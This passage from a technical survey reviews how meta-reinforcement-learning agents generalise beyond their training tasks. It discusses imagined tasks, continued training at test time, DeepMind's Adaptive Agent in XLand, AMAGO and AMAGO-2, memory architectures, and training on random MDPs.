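If the main problem is a mismatch between training and test tasks, one remedy is to make the training tasks more varied. Adding real tasks takes a lot of work, because someone has to design each environment and its rewards. Lee and Chung proposed a method that requires less of this work in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021). It combines the learned embeddings of several training tasks and uses a decoder to generate rewards for the combination. The policy then trains on these imagined tasks alongside the real ones.

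This gives the policy practice with beliefs that the real training tasks wouldn't produce, so it addresses the second problem that Zintgraf and colleagues predicted. Lee and Chung tested the method on gridworld navigation and simulated robots, with strictly separate training and test tasks, and it achieved much higher test returns than standard methods. But an imagined task can only recombine or extend what the decoder has learned. Mixing two goal positions may produce a third, but a robot is unlikely to learn to open a box from a mixture of pushing and button pressing.

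MetaBFM follows a similar principle without imagining complete tasks, because training on many values of $z$ covers objectives that nobody wrote down. Both approaches broaden the set of objectives more easily than the set of physical skills.

### Remedies that keep learning at test time

Another option is to keep updating the agent's weights in the new task. Gradient-based methods such as MAML do this with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so in theory they can eventually learn a task unlike those in training. If an RL² or VariBAD agent with fixed weights has learned a procedure that is wrong for the task, more experience may never correct it.

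Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues tested how much theoretical consistency matters in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021). Consistent methods could usually adapt to out-of-distribution tasks and inconsistent methods could not, although consistency didn't guarantee success in practice. When the researchers continued to train all parts of the inconsistent agents on the new tasks, those agents adapted as well as the gradient-based ones or better. Fixed weights are therefore a large part of the limitation, and continued training can overcome it in both RL² and decoupled agents.

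However, continued training takes far more experience than adaptation through memory, so it loses much of the speed that motivated meta-reinforcement learning. It also needs useful data, which an agent that never pulls arm U will not collect on its own.

Meta-training is less clearly necessary once weight updates are allowed. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-Tuning Versus Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mandi, Abbeel and James trained one agent on many tasks in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it on a new one. On video game and robot manipulation benchmarks, this did as well as or better than meta-reinforcement learning when the test tasks were different tasks rather than variations of the training ones. For a new kind of task, starting from a broadly trained agent may therefore help more than a learned adaptation procedure. Memory-based adaptation has the greatest advantage when the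 new task is similar enough to the training tasks that the agent can work out what to do in a few episodes.

METTA takes gradient steps during testing, but only on its within-episode memory. Najar and colleagues present these updates as a way to adapt to unseen kinds of task, but their comparisons gave mixed results. Switching off the updates greatly reduced performance in the sparse-reward maze. It also hurt performance on an ML1 pushing skill with a hidden goal, where success was much lower in the first episode and still lower after 25. On ML10, the updates made little difference.

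The updates therefore help when the agent has to gather information about a hidden goal, but they don't explain METTA's success on the held-out skills of ML10, where other parts of the design mattered more. When METTA could not combine information across episodes, its success rate on them stayed at around 30%. Replacing its within-episode memory with a GRU or Mamba also made generalisation much worse, although every version learned the training tasks well. A linear transformer, which stores associations with a simpler update rule, generalised much better than either. The kind of memory evidently matters for new skills, but gradient steps at test time are not the only way to improve generalisation.

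### Whether decoupling widens generalisation

None of these experiments shows that giving task inference its own training signal is enough to make agents generalise more widely. The Tiger transfer experiment by Kuo and colleagues comes closest to a matched test. The predictive agent beat RL² after the reports became more accurate, but it had also performed better before the change. In the humanoid experiment, a separately trained inference module helped less outside the training range than inside it.

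The Meta-World results don't favour decoupling either. METTA trains its memory and policy together from reward alone, yet it did better on held-out skills than VariBAD in the comparison by Najar and colleagues. It also did better than RL², which is trained end to end too, and this suggests that memory architecture is an important factor. One of the features that helped METTA on new tasks was feeding the current state directly to the policy. VariBAD does this too, and an end-to-end agent can easily adopt it.

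Decoupling alone is unlikely to help much on tasks outside the training distribution, because VariBAD's encoder learns from the same training tasks as the policy. Improving the prediction loss makes the encoder more accurate on those tasks but gives it no information about others. If training never includes goals in the west, both the encoder and an RL² network learn to ignore them. A precise belief could even hurt performance if it leads the agent to stop exploring too early.

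Decoupling makes some remedies easier to apply. Lee and Chung needed a decoder to generate rewards for imagined tasks. MetaBFM could use regression instead of learned inference to identify the reward because its policy accepts a separate description of the objective. In both cases, the separate parts let the policy train on a wider range of objectives, which improved generalisation. An RL² agent would need the environment itself to provide the same range of tasks.

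Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that VariBAD's decoder could also help detect unfamiliar tasks, since large prediction errors during testing might mean that the agent is outside its training distribution and needs further training. They did not test this, and VariBAD normally discards the decoder after training. The check would also cover only what the decoder predicts, which was just the reward in the locomotion experiments.

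## Training on very large and varied sets of tasks

Most of the agents in those tests had trained on narrow sets of tasks, such as one robot with different target speeds or a few dozen robot-arm skills, so their failures on new kinds of task could come from the method or from too little variety in training. To find out which, researchers have trained similar agents on up to billions of computer-generated tasks. The best-known example is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023).

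### How the Adaptive Agent's tasks are built

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task combines a world, which fixes the terrain and the objects' positions, with a game, which fixes a goal and some rules. For example, the goal might be to hold a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as it holds one. If there is no black cube at first, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid into one when they come close together. AdA receives a description of the goal, but some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects to combine.

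To make a game, the generator picks a goal and a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to produce the objects it needs. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up a necessary object and make the task unsolvable. Four shapes, three colours and a few relations such as "near" and "hold" allow at least $10^{40}$ different tasks. Bauer and colleagues drew a pool of 25 billion by pairing 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or at most 300 steps, and a training trial has one to six episodes.

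### A transformer trained with the RL² objective

AdA keeps the RL² objective but uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network as its memory. Its learning algorithm, Muesli, also trains the agent to predict rewards, values and action probabilities a few steps ahead. But AdA has no separate training signal for task inference or exploration, so it is still end-to-end.

Bauer and colleagues compared this transformer with a GRU and with a GRU that could also attend to 64 of its own past hidden states. All three agents had 76 million parameters and trained for 50 billion steps. The plain GRU failed to adapt, while the GRU with attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. The comparison used one random seed per design and matched the networks' size but not their computation. It is good evidence that attention helps on these tasks, but it doesn't show which memory performs best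 for a given amount of computation.

Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so AdA also needs a curriculum. One method runs each candidate task ten times with the current agent and ten times with a policy that does nothing. It accepts the task if doing nothing scores poorly, the agent doesn't yet score well, and the two get clearly different results. The other method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's value predictions were most wrong in the last episode of the trial. It ignores errors in earlier episodes because they may only mean that the agent was still exploring. Both methods worked far better than drawing tasks at random, and replay worked best, especially in long trials. The selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method selected for complexity directly.

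Large networks also needed a teacher at the start of training. For the first four billion steps, AdA learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained network, while still choosing its own actions. Without a teacher, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher it did clearly better.

### Test tasks and human players

The first test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with games and world layouts that AdA had not trained on. On more than 80% of them, AdA scored higher in its last episode when it had more episodes to practise in. The RL² objective therefore does not limit agents to narrow adaptation, though AdA needed attention, a curriculum and a teacher to adapt more broadly.

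For the second test, Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with 100 human players, who first completed 23 practice tasks. AdA's score rose with the number of episodes about as steeply as the players' scores, or more steeply. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is more informative than the scores themselves. The comparison of rates doesn't measure how much experience each side needed beforehand. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, at least a century of play at the game's 30 frames per second.

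The hand-written tasks are a harder test of generalisation than the 1,000 generated ones, but they use the same objects and kinds of rule. They are also not entirely independent of training, because the researchers used scores on them to choose the best agent's settings.

People could solve a few of these tasks that AdA could not. One requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better on some tasks when a trained agent first demonstrated them by controlling AdA's body for an episode, even though AdA had never trained with demonstrations. In early experiments, human demonstrations also helped greatly on some tasks, but Bauer and colleagues concluded that such demonstrations could not overcome the limits of AdA's task distribution.

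### Model size, memory length and number of tasks

Scores on the generated test tasks rose steadily as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters. The gains were largest when the agent had many episodes and were especially clear on the tasks where it scored lowest. Larger models also needed fewer training steps, but the largest was not always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

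Lengthening the memory helped even when the whole trial already fit within its theoretical reach. Five episodes take at most 1,500 steps, yet scores after five episodes kept rising as that reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. Bauer and colleagues explain that the theoretical reach includes information that survives only indirectly, inside later activations, and that directly stored activations are easier for the transformer to use.

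The length of training trials also limited adaptation. Agents trained on trials of up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. An agent trained on trials of up to 24 episodes, with four times the memory reach, kept adapting for more than 30 minutes. Extending the memory's reach without lengthening the training trials did not help.

Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents trained on a pool of 200 million. The larger model gained more from the larger pool, which suggests that large models overfit more easily to a small pool. Two pool sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger pool had both more worlds and more games, so the result doesn't show which kind of variety mattered.

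### AMAGO: long memories and reused data

XLand is not open to outside researchers. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) introduced an open-source agent that also trains a transformer end to end but reuses old trials. Ni and colleagues had found that a recurrent agent needed separate memories for its actor and critic. AMAGO trains both on one shared transformer and prevents the actor's loss from changing the critic's output layers. This makes it practical to train on long sequences.

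AMAGO also learns with several discount factors at once and usually chooses actions using a discount factor of at least 0.999, while most earlier methods became unstable above 0.99. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight at 0.999, compared with 0.7% at 0.99.

On nine tests that depend heavily on recall, AMAGO averaged 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for a GRU agent trained on-policy. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, but AMAGO's transformer still did better when Grigsby and colleagues replaced it with a GRU on some of these tests. In a corridor where the agent sees a cue only at the first step, AMAGO could still use the cue 10,000 steps later, and GPU memory limits kept the researchers from testing longer delays.

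Reusing old data also lets AMAGO learn from failed attempts. If the agent had to visit places A, B and C but reached only A and then D, the training program can replay the attempt as if the instruction had been to visit A and D. This was essential in large mazes, where the agent almost never earned a reward by chance. It also helped in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft where the agent follows instructions such as "make stone pickaxe". The test mazes and worlds were new, but the same generators produced them and the training ones.

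### AMAGO-2 and the difficulty of adding more games

Adding more varied tasks can make training fail before the variety has any benefit. Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, call this the multi-task barrier and attribute part of it to rewards on different scales. If a critic's predictions are 10% off, the squared error is about 10,000 in a game with returns of about 1,000 but only about 0.01 in a game with returns of about 1, so the second game has little effect on training.

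The usual remedy is to rescale each game's rewards separately, but this requires task labels. AMAGO-2 instead turns value prediction into a choice between numbered ranges of return, which makes errors on different scales comparable. Its policy learns to imitate stored actions that the critic rates above the policy's own average:

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[\,Q(h_t,a_t) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,Q(h_t,a')\,\right]\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

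The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying every value by 100 therefore leaves this loss unchanged.

The researchers tested this on five video games by multiplying one game's rewards by 100 and dividing another's by 10. The agent with standard losses still learned the first game but failed to improve on the other four, while AMAGO-2 lost much less performance. They tested the agents on new levels of the training games. In a separate experiment, they randomly split 68 kinds of gridworld task into training and test sets. Performance clearly improved from the first attempt to the second on only a few tasks, so this suite provides little evidence about adaptation.

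Grigsby and colleagues consider 45 training skills, as in Meta-World's ML45, too few for an agent to learn how to adapt to a new skill. If they are right, failure on the held-out skills is due more to the small number of training skills than to RL². But a larger set would help only if the agent could learn all of it, and AMAGO-2 addresses that problem.

### Recurrent and transformer memories in longer trials

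AdA's results favour transformers, but the ranking can change when a trial lasts longer than those in training. The experiments in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* gave several memories AMAGO's learning algorithm and 8 million steps each, with three seeds. In one test, the agent repeatedly looks for a key and then a door in a dark room. In the other, it looks for three goals in a maze with scrambled controls. Training tasks lasted 500 steps, and some tests lasted 4,000:

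| Memory | Doors in 500-step test | Doors in last 500 of 4,000 steps | Share of maze goals in 500-step test | Maze goals in last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 0.64 | 19.1 |
| Summary memory | 29.1 | 46.0 | 0.80 | 26.6 |

The summary memory is a transformer that attends to a short buffer of recent steps. Every 32 steps, it rewrites a fixed-size summary of all earlier steps and clears the buffer. The full-history transformer had to handle contexts far longer than any in training, and in the maze it almost stopped reaching goals. Wiping its memory at the start of each attempt did not prevent this, so too much old information can't be the whole explanation.

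All the test rooms and mazes were newly generated by the training generators, so a change in trial length alone was enough to cause the failure. The agents had the same amount of experience but different amounts of computation. Neither this comparison nor AdA's included a state-space model.

### Random decision processes and unfamiliar games

AdA's tasks required a team of developers, but random MDPs take almost no effort to produce. For *OmniRL*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of training tasks by randomising transitions and rewards, much as Duan and colleagues had done on a smaller scale in 2016. According to the project page (FutureAGI, *OmniRL*), an agent with few training tasks learns "task recognition", meaning that it memorises a skill for each task and then only has to identify which task it faces. With a very large set of tasks, memorising becomes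 impractical, so a general learning procedure should be the better solution.

In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, Zighem and Vie (2026) trained a network only on randomly generated MDPs with up to a few dozen states, then tested it on two standard gridworlds. The network typically solved a 5×5 grid in 6 episodes, while UCB-VI, an algorithm that favours rarely tried actions, took 53. On Frozen Lake, the network needed 27 episodes and UCB-VI needed 46. The test tasks were hand-made, but they resemble some of the training tasks because the random generator includes grid layouts, slippery movement and sparse rewards. Zighem and Vie expect that transfer from tasks with about 50 states to tasks with 500 will remain hard.

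Their network learns to predict the best policy for each training task from records of exploration, rather than training on the RL² objective. This target doesn't directly train the network to explore well, and neither does imitating an informed expert, which Ortega and colleagues analysed.

The clearest test outside the training generators uses language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes ORBIT, which trains a model over several episodes on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on different ones, including Mastermind and mazes. After training, a model with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2 on the test games and clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. However, Mastermind probably appears in the model's pretraining data, so the game may not be new to the model even though it was left out of meta-training.

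### Held-out draws and tasks outside the generator

Held-out tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so training on more tasks prepares the agent for them even if no task ever repeats. AdA depends on this, because 100 billion steps would have covered only about 5% of its task pool even if every trial had been as short as possible and used a new task.

For the same reason, held-out draws are a poor test of performance on rare tasks. Suppose one task in a million requires the agent to use a tool. A test set of 1,000 draws has a 0.1% chance of including such a task, so an agent that can't use tools could still get a perfect score. The agent may have had almost no practice at the task even though the generator can produce it, as probably happened with AdA's tool task. More training, or a curriculum that finds such tasks, could fix that lack of practice.

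Other tasks can never appear. For example, XLand's generator never produces the goal of building the tallest possible tower, because each of its goals involves at most two objects. The input format also limits which tasks can be included, since researchers usually assume that all tasks share one observation space, as Hoppmann and Scholz note.

On an optimistic reading, agents will have less need to go beyond their training distribution as task generators grow, because most tasks that people care about will resemble something the agents have practised. AdA's results on the hand-written tasks support this view, as do Zighem and Vie's on gridworlds. ORBIT's results also fit if pretraining on text counts as part of the model's experience.

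The other interpretation is that training on more varied tasks extends the range over which agents can adapt, but doesn't remove the limit. AdA stopped improving after 13 episodes when its training trials had six, and adapted for longer when those trials were longer. The full-history transformer failed in familiar kinds of maze when the test ran eight times as long as training. Both agents performed well within or near the range they were trained on, but not far beyond it.

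The evidence fits the second reading better, but the first could still hold in practice where someone can build a generator that covers the tasks of interest. Grigsby and colleagues point out in their 2026 MetaBFM paper that environments are rapidly becoming easier to generate, while a wide range of useful reward functions remains hard to design. Training tasks may therefore become varied in layout and physics sooner than in objectives. The AdA study compared agents trained on two task pools but tested both on tasks drawn from XLand, so it can't show how far the benefits of varied training extend to tasks outside the generator.
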